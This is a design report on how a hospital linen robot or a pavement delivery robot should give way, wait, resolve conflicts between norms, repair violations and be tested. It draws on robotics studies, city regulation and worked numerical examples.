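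| | Hospital corridor | City pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the path | 1.80 m | 1.50 m |
| Other obstacle | none | 0.50 m |
| Gap between robot and wall | 0.05 m | none |
| Width of the robot | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| Clear width | 1.15 m | 0.40 m |

The accessibility standards for American buildings require a clear width of 0.915 m (36 inches) along a wheelchair route. They allow 0.815 m at a narrow point no more than 0.61 m long, but many delivery robots are longer than that. For pavements, the US Access Board's 2023 guidelines specify 1.22 m. The corridor exceeds the building standard by 23 cm, but the pavement falls more than half a metre short of it, and even a person on foot would have to turn sideways to get through.

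A 1.15 m gap meets the standard for one wheelchair but is too narrow for a ward. Two wheelchairs need about 1.5 m to pass each other. A hospital bed is roughly 1 m wide, so a porter pushing one through would have 7 or 8 cm on each side. The robot can wait there while people come and go on foot, but it has to leave when a bed approaches.

A designer can also use this sum to find where the robot may stop. *Where can I park my robot?* by Glas and Smart does this for Astro, Amazon's household robot. If a person needs a width *d* to get by, a robot blocks any passage narrower than *r* + *d*, wherever it stands, and never blocks one at least *r* + 2*d* wide. At widths in between, people can pass only if the robot keeps to the edge.

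For a 0.6 m robot and a wheelchair route of 0.915 m, the two limits are 1.515 m and 2.43 m. The corridor's width is between them, so the robot may wait there if it stays within 28 cm of the wall. It may not stop on the pavement, which would be 1.5 cm too narrow even at its full 1.5 m width, without the obstacle. Glas and Smart tried values of *d* from 0.25 to 0.70 m, but a hospital that used these would leave wheelchair users too little room to pass.

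### Places where the robot must never stop

Measuring the pavement's width might not have kept the Pittsburgh robot off the ramp. A pavement can be four metres wide at a crossing, which lets people on foot easily walk round a robot, but a wheelchair user still has only the ramp. Designers should therefore measure clear width along the route of the person with the fewest alternatives. If that person has only one way through, the robot must not stop there.

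On a hospital map, the places a robot should not block include doorways, ramps, fire exits and the floor outside each lift. The marked area has to be larger than the opening. A bed comes out of a lift lengthwise, so the robot should leave at least a bed's length of floor clear in front of the doors, or a little over 2 m. If a door opens into the corridor, the area should include the floor it swings over.

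Marking the map isn't enough, because the robot will still stop in a doorway if somebody steps in front of it. It should also follow the rule drivers use at box junctions and not enter until there is room to leave. Before going through a doorway, the linen robot should check that there is a clear space beyond it at least as long as the robot. A pavement robot should check that the far ramp is clear before it leaves the near kerb. If somebody then blocks the way out, the robot should back out of the marked area as soon as that is safe.

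Some places are fine for a robot to stop in at one time but not at another. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed a cleaning robot sweeping the empty floor around an airport gate. Moments later, passengers began leaving a plane, and the robot got stuck among them behind a luggage trolley until a supervisor drove it away. A hospital robot's map can include similar busy times, such as visiting hours and the times when patients are taken to surgery.

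Ackerman doubted that a robot had any good place to wait at a crossing. She may be right about some crossings, and where she is, the robot should take another route.

### Choosing where to wait

Kitade, Satake and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding suitable locations for waiting*, found that people waiting for somebody in a shopping centre try not to disturb pedestrians or the activities of the shops. The researchers had a robot choose its waiting places by the same criteria. It estimated the disturbance to pedestrians from laser-tracked records of where people walked, and the disturbance to shops from their visibility. Users thought it chose more suitable places than a robot that chose at random, and more suitable places than they had chosen when steering it themselves.

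On a ward, the equivalent of a shop front is anything people need to reach or read, such as a sink, a linen cupboard or the whiteboard with the bed numbers. A robot parked in front of the hand gel is in the way even if it leaves plenty of room to pass.

A hospital that has just bought a robot won't have records of where people walk, but Glas and Smart's method needs only the robot's floor map. Their software draws a line down the middle of each open space to approximate the walking paths, removes the branches that lead into corners, and marks the places where a parked robot would block a path. It captured 74% of the parking preferences of 34 Amazon employees, who had coloured in good and bad spots on maps of their own homes. The method doesn't detect sinks or cupboards, so the designers should have staff correct the result.

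Alcoves are especially useful. In a computer game described in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (Zhou, Hunt and Bode, 2026), 56 people escaped from a hotel along a corridor containing four robots. They ranked four kinds of robot behaviour from 1 (best) to 4.

| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled aside, into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
| Moved along the walls towards the exit | 2.25 |
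| Froze | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest path down the middle | 3.55 |

Half the participants played in a corridor with niches. When the robots moved along the walls and ignored the niches, these participants felt more delayed, although nothing obstructed them. All the participants were under 35 and met the robots alone, so the game is weak evidence about a real evacuation. But it suggests that people notice when a robot ignores an obvious place to get out of the way.

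The distance between waiting places also determines how early the robot must detect an approaching bed. If they are 8 m apart, the robot is never more than 4 m from one, and at 0.4 m/s it needs up to 10 seconds to get there. A bed moving at 1 m/s covers 10 m in that time. The robot must detect the bed at least 6 m away if the waiting place is 4 m behind the robot, and at least 14 m away if it is 4 m ahead, towards the bed. If the robot's sensors don't reach that far, the ward needs more waiting places or a faster robot.

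### Moving aside early

Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, tested how early a robot should make room. In a mock-up of an apartment corridor, 42 employees of a Toyota company walked towards a delivery robot. One version drove down the middle and moved to the side when the person was 8 m away. The others kept to one side throughout and carried on, slowed down or stopped when they got near the person.

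Participants rated the early move safer and smoother than all three alternatives. They also rated it more polite than carrying on or slowing down, though not significantly more polite than stopping.

Timing helps explain why distance matters. The robot travelled at 0.4 m/s, so it and a person walking at 1.3 m/s would approach each other at 1.7 m/s. They would meet in nearly five seconds from 8 m away, but in 0.7 seconds from 1.2 m, where the other versions slowed or stopped. The robot could move sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s, so shifting 35 cm took it at least 1.75 seconds. If it began to move aside at 1.2 m, it would still be moving aside when the person reached it.

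The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the robot that moved early also ended up 20 cm closer to the wall, and people may just have liked the extra room. Moving earlier is also not always better. In a pilot study with ten people, some found the move confusing at 10 m, while 6 m felt uncomfortably close. At blind corners, none of the versions did clearly better, since a robot can't react at 8 m to somebody it can't detect. Shiba and colleagues suggest adding light or sound there.

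People also need to understand what the robot is doing. In another of Brown and colleagues' clips, a cleaning robot halts in front of a couple and a mother with her child, and they all stop. After a few seconds they start to walk round it. The robot sets off again into the path of the mother and child, who have to hurry to get ahead of it. When a robot stops, people can't tell whether it is giving way or stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the *halting problem*. A robot that has pulled in to the wall is much easier to interpret, provided it stays there until everybody has passed.

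### When the planner finds no safe move

Robots also stop when nobody has asked them to give way. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) defines the *freezing robot problem* as a situation in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stands still or makes pointless manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

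One cause is that predictions become less certain further ahead. Suppose a nurse 0.5 m wide is walking towards the linen robot, and the planner allows for her drifting up to 0.3 m to either side each second. After three seconds, she could be anywhere in a strip 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3 m wide. In a 2.4 m corridor, that leaves the robot only 10 cm, so the planner rejects every path, even though she will almost certainly keep to one side.

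*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knows exactly where everybody is heading can freeze if its planner doesn't model cooperation. Three visitors walking abreast may fill the corridor, but they will probably bunch up when they notice the trolley. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this.

A robot can also behave badly well before it freezes. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite experiments in which navigation became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre (about 5 to 13 people in a corridor 2.4 m wide and 10 m long), while freezing began only at 0.55. They argue that robots misjudge how willing people are to make room, because that willingness changes as people get closer. In their example, a single simulated case, a person and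 a robot meet at a door wide enough for both. If the robot expects the person to walk straight through, it dodges needlessly. If it expects her to make as much room as she would in the open, it predicts that she will rush through the gap, and plans to rush as well. They pass smoothly only when the planner lets both adjust as they approach.

Planners that rely on cooperation work only if people step aside, and some people can't. Ackerman had nowhere to go but the road or the kerb. A hospital should therefore have its robot plan routes that don't require beds, wheelchairs, walking frames or guide dogs to make way, and that require at most a small change of course from other people.

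Recent systems cope better with crowds, but they can still get stuck. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that follows the flow of pedestrians. The robot crossed a crowded science museum 20 times, often among about ten people, without freezing or hitting anyone. But a supervisor held its handle throughout, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor. The navigation system in *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) generally behaved well around pedestrians, but in a narrow passage with people and other robots it kept stopping until someone intervened. It also got stuck at a crossing when a pedestrian stayed nearby.

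A robot therefore needs a plan for when it can't find a way forward. Reversing is often the best choice, because the robot has just driven along that route. If somebody is approaching and the robot has made no progress for a few seconds, it should reverse slowly to the last waiting place it passed. This requires rear sensors, which the museum robot didn't have. If the way back is also blocked, the robot should move as close to the wall as it can, show a light and call staff. Staff should also be able to release its brakes and push it aside, so that they can move it even when its battery is flat.

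### Speaking up is not giving way

In *NormAct*'s "giving way" task, planners complied in 38.0% of attempts without help, 90.0% with a broad reminder and 97.0% with the rule stated. Joint success was the same at each level.

These figures don't show that the planners can keep a path clear. In the task, the planner's goal is to take a teddy bear from a yard where a person is in the way. It complies if it speaks to the person before moving to the bear, or if it never moves to the bear. Speaking to the person also counts as achieving the goal, so a planner that says "excuse me" and then does nothing gets full marks. The test doesn't measure how much room anybody has. It also has a person blocking the robot, whereas the hospital is mainly concerned about a robot blocking a person.

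A linen robot with this habit could roll up to a porter pushing a bed, greet him politely and stay in his way. It might also interrupt a conversation to greet him.

### Robots on city pavements

Delivery robots have made blocked pavements a political issue, most visibly in Chicago. The city licensed Coco to run a pilot in November 2024, and Serve Robotics joined in September 2025. A resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to pause the pilot after feeling the instinct to get out of a robot's way on the pavement. CBS News reported that the petition had over 800 signatures that autumn (*Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*) and more than 4,600 by October 2026 (*Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*). The complaints include obstruction, collisions with street fixtures and effects on children and pets.

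Early in 2026, La Spata, who represents Chicago's 1st Ward, asked residents whether the robots should operate in more of the ward. About 500 people responded, and Futurism reports that nearly 83% strongly disagreed. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so it can't measure opinion in the whole ward. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep the area it already served. By June, Chicago had banned the robots from two small areas, according to MyJoyOnline.

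At the end of August, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging a pavement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that the company apologised and said several robots had rerouted at the same time while leaving their station. Each robot might have left enough room by itself, so an operator with several robots has to calculate clear width for all of them together, as does a hospital with more than one trolley.

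In early December 2026, Serve expanded its food delivery robot service to three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, as CBS News reported in *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it or stops it sooner.

Glendale, California, came close to banning delivery robots but then chose to regulate them. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor who later became mayor, had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. In spring 2026 the council voted 3–2 to bring forward a moratorium, although the mayor at the time said he saw no problem with the robots and that they stopped for pedestrians (Butcher, *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*). By July the council had decided to develop a pilot instead. In September it approved one year of operation for two companies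 with 30 robots each, once they agree to the city's rules (Butcher, *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*). The city can cancel the agreements with 30 days' notice. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021.

The operators reply that their robots are careful and replace car journeys. Serve told Glendale's council that its 20,000 deliveries there had meant 20,000 fewer car trips, which assumes that every order would otherwise have gone by car (Butcher, in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*). In Chicago, a Serve representative said that robot delivery was optional for customers, which is true, but pedestrians who have to step off the pavement for a robot haven't chosen it.

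In Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official who manages Santa Monica's programme said complaints about the city's 50 to 100 Coco robots were infrequent. This suggests that such robots don't always cause an uproar, but it is weaker evidence of how often they block people, since somebody who has to turn back may not know whom to tell. Nearby West Hollywood now penalises accessibility violations and robots that leave their permitted area, and spends the proceeds on making pavements more accessible.

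No common technical rule specifies how a robot should give way. ISO 4448, the international series on robots in public places, began in 2024 with a technical report, which informs designers but sets no requirements. Local rules vary, and state law can restrict them. Florida, for example, doesn't let its cities ban the robots or limit their number. In June 2026 the Florida city of Coral Gables set a speed limit of 11 km/h, required robots always to yield to pedestrians, and banned them from standing on a pavement for more than 30 minutes except to load or deliver. Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026) quotes the vice-mayor's complaint that the robots don't move aside for disabled people and drive down the centre of even wide pavements.

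The new rules only partly address that complaint. An operator could argue that a robot yields whenever it stops, even if it stops in the middle of the pavement. The time limit may prevent robots from parking there, but Ackerman could not have waited 30 seconds. It would be more useful to set a minimum clear width and require robots to move promptly when somebody can't get past. The co-founder of another operator, Robot.com, told Tu that robots don't belong on pavements too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair, but declined to name a width. For a robot 0.6 m wide, the pavement would have to be about 1.52 m wide under the American building standard and 1.82 m under the pavement guidelines.

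## When norms conflict or should be broken

A robot can have good norms about conversations and pathways and sometimes be unable to follow both. Suppose two nurses are talking across a corridor, one by each wall, and a linen robot has stopped a few metres away to wait for them. A porter pushing a patient on a bed comes up behind the robot and needs to turn into the room beside it. The bed prevents the robot from reversing, and the only free place to wait is beyond the nurses. If the robot stays, it blocks the bed, and if it drives on, it passes between the nurses while they're talking. It could ask them to move, but that would also interrupt them, though less rudely.

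A conflict like this can make a robot's reasoning useless before it chooses an action. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) explain in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that in standard logics of obligation, two duties that can't both be met imply that everything is a duty. The robot could then derive a duty to do anything, such as park in the lift. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method avoids this by letting a robot break a norm but counting a penalty when it does.

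### Putting a price on violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz write norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some future step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". Two corridor norms might look like this:

G ¬*between*

G (*blocking* → F ¬*blocking*)

The conversation norm requires the robot never to be between people who are talking. The pathway norm requires a robot that blocks the way to move clear at some later time. This is weaker than it looks, because a robot that moves after an hour satisfies it. Replacing F ("eventually") with X ("next") would require the robot to be clear by the next step. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) plan car movements with a related logic that can set a time limit, such as ten seconds,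 and measure how badly a movement breaks a rule.

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, each norm has a weight. At every step the planner chooses an action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm costs its weight at each step, so a long violation costs more than a short one. The planner then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total:

cost = *W*₀ + γ*W*₁ + γ²*W*₂ + …

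*W*₀ is the combined weight of the norms the robot suspends now, *W*₁ is the combined weight of those it suspends at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less and the total stays finite.

This approach was tested on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not talking to people who are speaking 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury to people 40,000. In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person who might later step on it is on the phone in the next room. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. Ignoring the glass for even one step would carry a penalty of about 5,000 because of the risk to the person. The robot could also warn the person, who has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. The penalty is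 then 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 for the interruption, plus 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 for leaving the glass on the floor forever. The total of 103.96 is the lowest of the three, so the robot interrupts the call.

That is what a considerate person would do, but the robot's choice depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Nearly all of the 103.96 comes from the dirty floor. If the weight for cleanliness were 2 instead of 1, the total for warning the person would be about 204, and the robot would damage itself on the glass instead. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 has the same effect, and nurses have no opinion about what γ should be. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

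The method also assumes that the robot knows how likely each outcome is, and it gets slower as norms are added. At each step, the planner has 64 combinations of norms to keep or suspend if there are six norms, and more than a million if there are 20. This is another reason to keep the list of norms short.

### Four ways past the nurses

In the same corridor without the bed, the robot can drive between the nurses, say "excuse me", take a detour or wait. In this invented example, driving between them carries a penalty of 6 and takes no extra time. Asking carries a penalty of 2 and takes 10 seconds. The detour takes a minute and a half and waiting takes two minutes, and neither bothers anybody. If each minute of delay adds *d* to the penalty, the totals are as follows.

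| Option | Total cost | Clean linen (*d* = 1) | Urgent medicine (*d* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass between the nurses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Say "excuse me" | 2 + *d*/6 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Take the detour | 1.5*d* | 1.5 | 15 |
| Wait | 2*d* | 2 | 20 |

The robot takes the detour when it is carrying linen and asks when it is carrying urgent medicine. The choice switches when the penalty for delay, *d*, reaches 1.5 a minute, where 2 + *d*/6 equals 1.5*d*. Driving straight through has the lowest penalty only when *d* is above 24 a minute.

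With the bed back in place, the robot can no longer take the detour, and its waiting delays a patient. If the patient's delay adds 10 a minute to the penalty for late linen, waiting has a total penalty of 22, asking 3.8 and passing through 6, so the robot should ask. If a resuscitation team were stuck behind the robot and each minute carried a penalty of 100, the penalty for asking would rise to nearly 19, and the robot should pass through without asking.

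Small errors in these numbers matter little near the switching point, because the two options are almost equally good there. At *d* = 1.6, a robot that wrongly takes the detour does only about 0.13 worse. Large errors matter much more. If a supplier marks every load as urgent, the robot will say "excuse me" on every trip. Each interruption will look like the best choice, even at forty a day, because the calculation gives the fortieth the same weight as the first, although the nurses will certainly find it worse.

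### Where the weights come from

Kasenberg and Scheutz set their weights by hand, but Malle and colleagues propose to derive them from normative demand, which they would estimate from how consistently people follow a norm, how forcefully they tell others to follow it, and how strongly they react when somebody doesn't. For example, a nurse who shouts at a visitor for blocking a bed shows more demand than one who raises an eyebrow.

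It is hard to convert the strength of a norm's demand into a weight the robot can use when norms conflict. On the scale from 0 to 1, an outright prohibition is 0.5 from the midpoint and something people frown on might be 0.1 from it, a ratio of five to one, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's largest weight is 40,000 times their smallest. Someone has to choose the conversion, and that choice determines how many conversations the robot may interrupt to save a patient a minute.

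Staff can probably answer questions about trade-offs more easily than questions about weights. Few nurses could put a number on an interruption, but most could say how long a detour a linen robot should take to avoid one. If they answer three minutes, then 3*d* = 2 + *d*/6, and a minute's delay to the linen has a weight of about 0.7. The team should ask the same question about medicine, meals and an empty robot, and check whether the resulting weights fall in a sensible order.

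### Ranking the norms instead

A designer can rank the norms instead of setting exchange rates between them. A lower norm then affects the choice only between options that do equally well on every higher one. If keeping the pathway clear ranks above not interrupting conversations, the robot moves out of the way of a patient's bed no matter how many of the nurses' conversations it interrupts.

Halder and colleagues favour ranking, because suitable weights vary between scenarios, and people find them hard to tune and easy to misread. Adding up weighted penalties can also rule out a compromise. Suppose one route has a penalty of 10 for disturbing the nurses and 0 for delaying a patient, a second has 0 and 10, and a third has 6 for each. Staff might well prefer the third, but the robot will never choose it, whatever the weights, because one of the other two always has a lower total.

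Strict ranking has its own absurdities. The robot would interrupt every conversation on the ward to give a bed one more centimetre of room. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold for acceptable risk. Only the excess counts:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Suppose the ward accepts a 1% chance that the robot will delay a bed. Routes with a 0.2% chance and a 0.8% chance then count as equally safe, and the robot uses the conversation norm to choose between them. If every route exceeds 1%, the robot takes the one with the lowest risk.

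Rulebooks come from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a 2019 paper on self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook includes a score for how badly an action violates it, so designers have to consider what the robot should do when it must break the rule. For example, a robot that has to pass between two nurses can do so quickly and silently, or it can stop halfway and announce itself. Designers can rank some rules above others, give some equal rank and leave the rest unranked. Leaving rules unranked accurately reflects that the staff haven't decided, but it can leave the robot with several routes and no basis for choosing. Wongpiromsarn's program fills such gaps with a complete ranking that respects the partial one, so a programmer may end up deciding priorities that the ward staff hadn't.

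The remaining method is to ask a person, who may know things that a ranking leaves out. *Enabling Socially Competent navigation through incorporating HRI* (2019) describes preliminary trials of a robot that asked for permission to pass. When one of the two people in its way moved and the other didn't, the first asked the second to make room. The robot had not planned for this help, and would not have received it if it had computed a way through instead of asking. But asking takes time and attention, and it fails if nobody answers.

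A robot also can't learn when to ask just by copying. *ACME* (2026), a collection of recordings of robots among pedestrians, includes suitcase-shaped robots whose human operators said "excuse me" when they disturbed somebody. Often the operator was in the way and the robot was nowhere near anyone. A robot trained on those recordings might say "excuse me" when nobody is nearby.

A mixture of ranking and weighting seems best for the linen robot. The team can rank the few norms that protect people from being harmed or trapped, give each a threshold, and assign weights to the courtesies below them. The robot should ask a person when it has time and the answer could change its choice.

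### When people consent

It isn't rude for a robot to drive between two nurses who have waved it through. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz argue in *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (2019) that consent explains why people accept many actions that would otherwise break a norm. They borrow several kinds of consent from the law on intentional wrongs between private individuals. The corridor examples here were written for this report.

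| Kind of consent | What it means | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A nurse steps back and waves the robot through |
| Apparent | The person isn't willing, but seems to be | A nurse steps back to stretch, and the robot goes through |
| Presumed | Nobody has asked, but the person would agree | The robot cuts through a conversation to let a resuscitation team past |
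| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, even if this one objects | The robot holds a lift for the team while a visitor protests |
| Reluctant | The person gives in | A nurse sighs and moves for the fourth time that morning |

If a person actually consents to what a robot does, the robot does not wrong them. If they only appear to consent, the robot still wrongs them but has an excuse. For example, a robot that mistakes a nurse's stretching for consent has made a reasonable mistake, but it should still apologise. Reluctant consent may satisfy a court, but Sarathy and colleagues think a considerate person would look for another way. A robot that records only whether people moved would miss this reluctance and count a nurse who sighed and moved as a success.

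Roles can imply consent as well. In one of their examples, a cleaner throws out empty takeaway containers and some greeting cards after a patient has shared a meal with visitors. The patient owned both, but letting a cleaner in implies consent to clearing the containers, but not to throwing out the cards. Even asking whether to throw the cards away might be hurtful.

Consent has limits that a robot could easily overlook. People can withdraw it or attach conditions, and a small child or a confused patient may be unable to give it. One nurse can't consent for another or for a patient.

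### When a norm lapses

Presumed consent applies mainly in emergencies, and Sarathy and colleagues note that anyone who relies on it needs a strong legal justification. A hospital should be equally strict with its robots, and can list the signals that qualify as an emergency, such as a fire alarm or a call for the resuscitation team, so that a robot can't declare one because it is running late.

A norm that no longer applies is different from one that still applies but is outweighed. During a fire, the norm against speaking aloud at night no longer applies, so the planner adds no penalty for speaking and the robot has nothing to apologise for. When the robot interrupts two nurses for the sake of a patient on a bed, the norm against interrupting still applies and the nurses have still lost something. A planner that stores only a total penalty can't tell these cases apart, so it should also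 record which norms applied.

Designers can make a norm lapse by changing the robot's role. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) attach norms to roles and then assign each robot or person a role. A trolley carrying emergency blood could switch from "linen carrier" to "emergency courier" and take on a different set of norms, without anyone adjusting weights one by one. Their framework allows each agent only one role at a time, which is useful here because the old role's norms stop applying when the robot switches.

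Staff will also think of exceptions later. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a system that accepts new exceptions in plain sentences without changing the original norm. It answered questions correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The sentences followed restricted patterns, so an instruction like a nurse's "not now, unless it's for bed six" would be a harder test.

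### What a weight leaves out

A weight represents how much a norm matters but not why it exists. Passing between the nurses carries a penalty of 6 whether they are discussing a football match or one is telling the other that a patient has died. The designers could write a separate norm for bad news, but they could not list every case like this.

People take many things into account when judging whether someone may skip a queue. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about 25 situations at a deli, a bathroom and an airport, and analysed answers from 301 of them. Someone who has dropped a spoon can probably get another without queueing, but someone who wants a second soda probably can't, though both take the cashier only a moment. No simple rule fitted the answers. "You may skip the queue if you don't want the main thing it is for" roughly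 fitted some cases but not others, and people often disagreed about the same case.

Participants also rated how each situation would affect the people in it. Their verdicts were most closely related to how well off everyone would be if all people in that position skipped the queue. With robots, every trolley running the same software will actually do the same thing, so a designer can multiply one "excuse me" by the number of trips in a day and ask the nurses about hearing it that often.

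Awad and colleagues argue that fixed rules fail in unusual cases because they are too general, and that systems trained on examples fail on exceptions unlike any they were trained on. They propose a model that combines quick rules for ordinary cases with slower reasoning about when to override those rules. To decide this, the model starts with facts about the situation, then estimates who would gain or lose and what would happen if everybody did the same.

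The linen robot could use a simpler version. Its written norms would set the default penalties, and a vision-language model would judge how serious each case is. The model could raise the penalty for passing between two people from 6 to 20 if one of them seems upset, but it could lower the penalty only if somebody had clearly waved the robot on. If the model mistook a laugh for crying, the robot would take an unnecessary detour. Leaving the whole trade-off to the model would be riskier, since the planners in *NormAct* sacrificed the norm or the goal more often after being told the rule.

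### Repairing a violation

A robot that has broken a norm should first stop breaking it. If it has started to drive between two people who are talking, it should back out if it has only just entered the gap, or finish crossing if it is nearly through, because stopping in the middle prolongs the violation. A spoken apology interrupts them again, so for a small offence the robot should say very little, and nothing if they have already gone back to talking.

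Most research on repairing trust concerns what the robot says, and the results are discouraging. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reviewed 22 studies with 3,763 participants (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best, but repair attempts overall did so little better than saying nothing that Esterwood considers the benefit of no practical use. Repeated violations make repair harder. In an earlier study by the same researchers, trust didn't fully recover after three violations, even though the robot attempted a repair each time (World Economic Forum, 2023).

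The reason for a violation also affects whether people regain trust afterwards. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had people follow a virtual partner through a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored people's trust in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while admitting a choice restored only their trust in its ability. This is a problem for planners that minimise violation penalties, because they choose every violation they plan.

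A robot may regain more trust if it gives a better reason for what it did. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that people disapproved less, and trusted the robot more, when it named the norm or value it had upheld than when it only explained its action. This held even for people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The partner in the military simulation had put the mission ahead of its teammate's safety, which may be why its explanation did so little. A nurse will probably be annoyed to hear "I was behind schedule", but "A patient needed to get past" is a reason she would accept from a porter.

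To give such a reason, the robot has to know which norm it broke and why. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns norms written in temporal logic into ordinary sentences and answers "why" questions by comparing what the robot did with what it could have done. A companion system from 2019 lets people ask how the robot would behave if one norm were added or removed, and then make the change permanent. A ward manager could use this to check the effect of a new norm before the robot acts on it, although the hospital would have to limit who can make changes.

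Denials and promises are risky. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than a denial, and in which a denial was sometimes worse than silence. But in the game that *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) used, justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all helped. A hospital still shouldn't want its robot to deny things that happened, even if the denial works.

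*Robot Broken Promise?* found that a broken promise reduced trust significantly compared with a general apology. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) tested several messages, including this one: "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." The linen robot should not say this unless somebody has changed its software or norms, because otherwise it will do the same thing the next time it faces the same trade-off.

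For an ordinary violation, the robot should get out of the way, say something like "Sorry, a patient needed to pass", and leave. It should also log the norm it broke, the alternatives it rejected and any complaint. If the same apology appears in the log three times in a week, the ward manager and the designers should look at the costs, the route or the delivery times rather than the wording of the apology.

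## Testing the robot and adding the next norm

Before a hospital lets a linen robot work among patients, somebody has to decide whether it respects the ward's norms well enough. One good demonstration can't show this, because the robot may have gone around the two nurses by luck, or they may have moved out of its way. The hospital has to count enough of the right events.

### What to count

In this invented example, a team sends the robot on 100 trips past two people who are talking.

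| | Norm followed | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|
| Linen delivered | 70 | 15 |
| Linen not delivered | 12 | 3 |

In 100 trips, the robot delivered the linen on 85 and followed the norm on 82, but it did both on only 70. Joint success has to be counted separately, because a robot with the same two totals could have done both on anywhere from 67 to 82 trips. A supplier that reports only deliveries doesn't reveal that the robot disturbed people on 15 of them, and one that reports only compliance doesn't reveal that the robot failed to deliver on 12 of the compliant trips, possibly because it never set off.

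Somebody has to score the whole trip, because the linen ends up in the same room whether the robot drives around the nurses or between them. The test should use the instruction that staff will give, such as "Take the linen to room 12". Adding a reminder about conversations would spoil the test, because planners often follow a norm only when somebody mentions it, as they did in *NormAct*. The robot's permanent settings can include norms, because the robot will have those settings on the ward too.

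The team should count encounters, meaning occasions on which the norm applied. A robot that works only at 3 a.m. could go a month without interrupting a conversation because it never came across one. The team should also define a violation in writing before testing starts, for example as any part of the robot entering the space between two people who are talking. Otherwise scorers will tend to excuse borderline cases.

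In 2023, Francis and colleagues tried to make such tests comparable. They defined a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals without making things worse for those around it. They listed eight principles for judging one: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative when nobody else does, and fitting the context, which determines how much the other seven matter.

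A ward manager can't tell from principles this broad, or from the usual measurements, whether the robot blocks doorways. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 of these measurements, including collisions, distance from people and time spent in somebody's personal space, but none records whether the robot split up a conversation or stopped in a doorway. Arena-Bench, one of the tests in the review *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), measures collisions and success. A robot could get full marks on it while repeatedly driving between nurses who are talking, as long as it touched nobody. A hospital should keep the standard measurements, but it also needs a separate count for each of its own norms.

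### How many encounters are enough

If a robot breaks a norm with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%. For 300 encounters:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

A robot with no violations in 300 encounters may therefore still break the norm as much as about 1% of the time. At 40 conversations a day, that would be about 12 interruptions a month. When a test finds no violations, dividing 3 by the number of encounters gives a quick estimate of this limit. A single violation in 300 encounters raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 475 encounters in total to bring it back to 1%.

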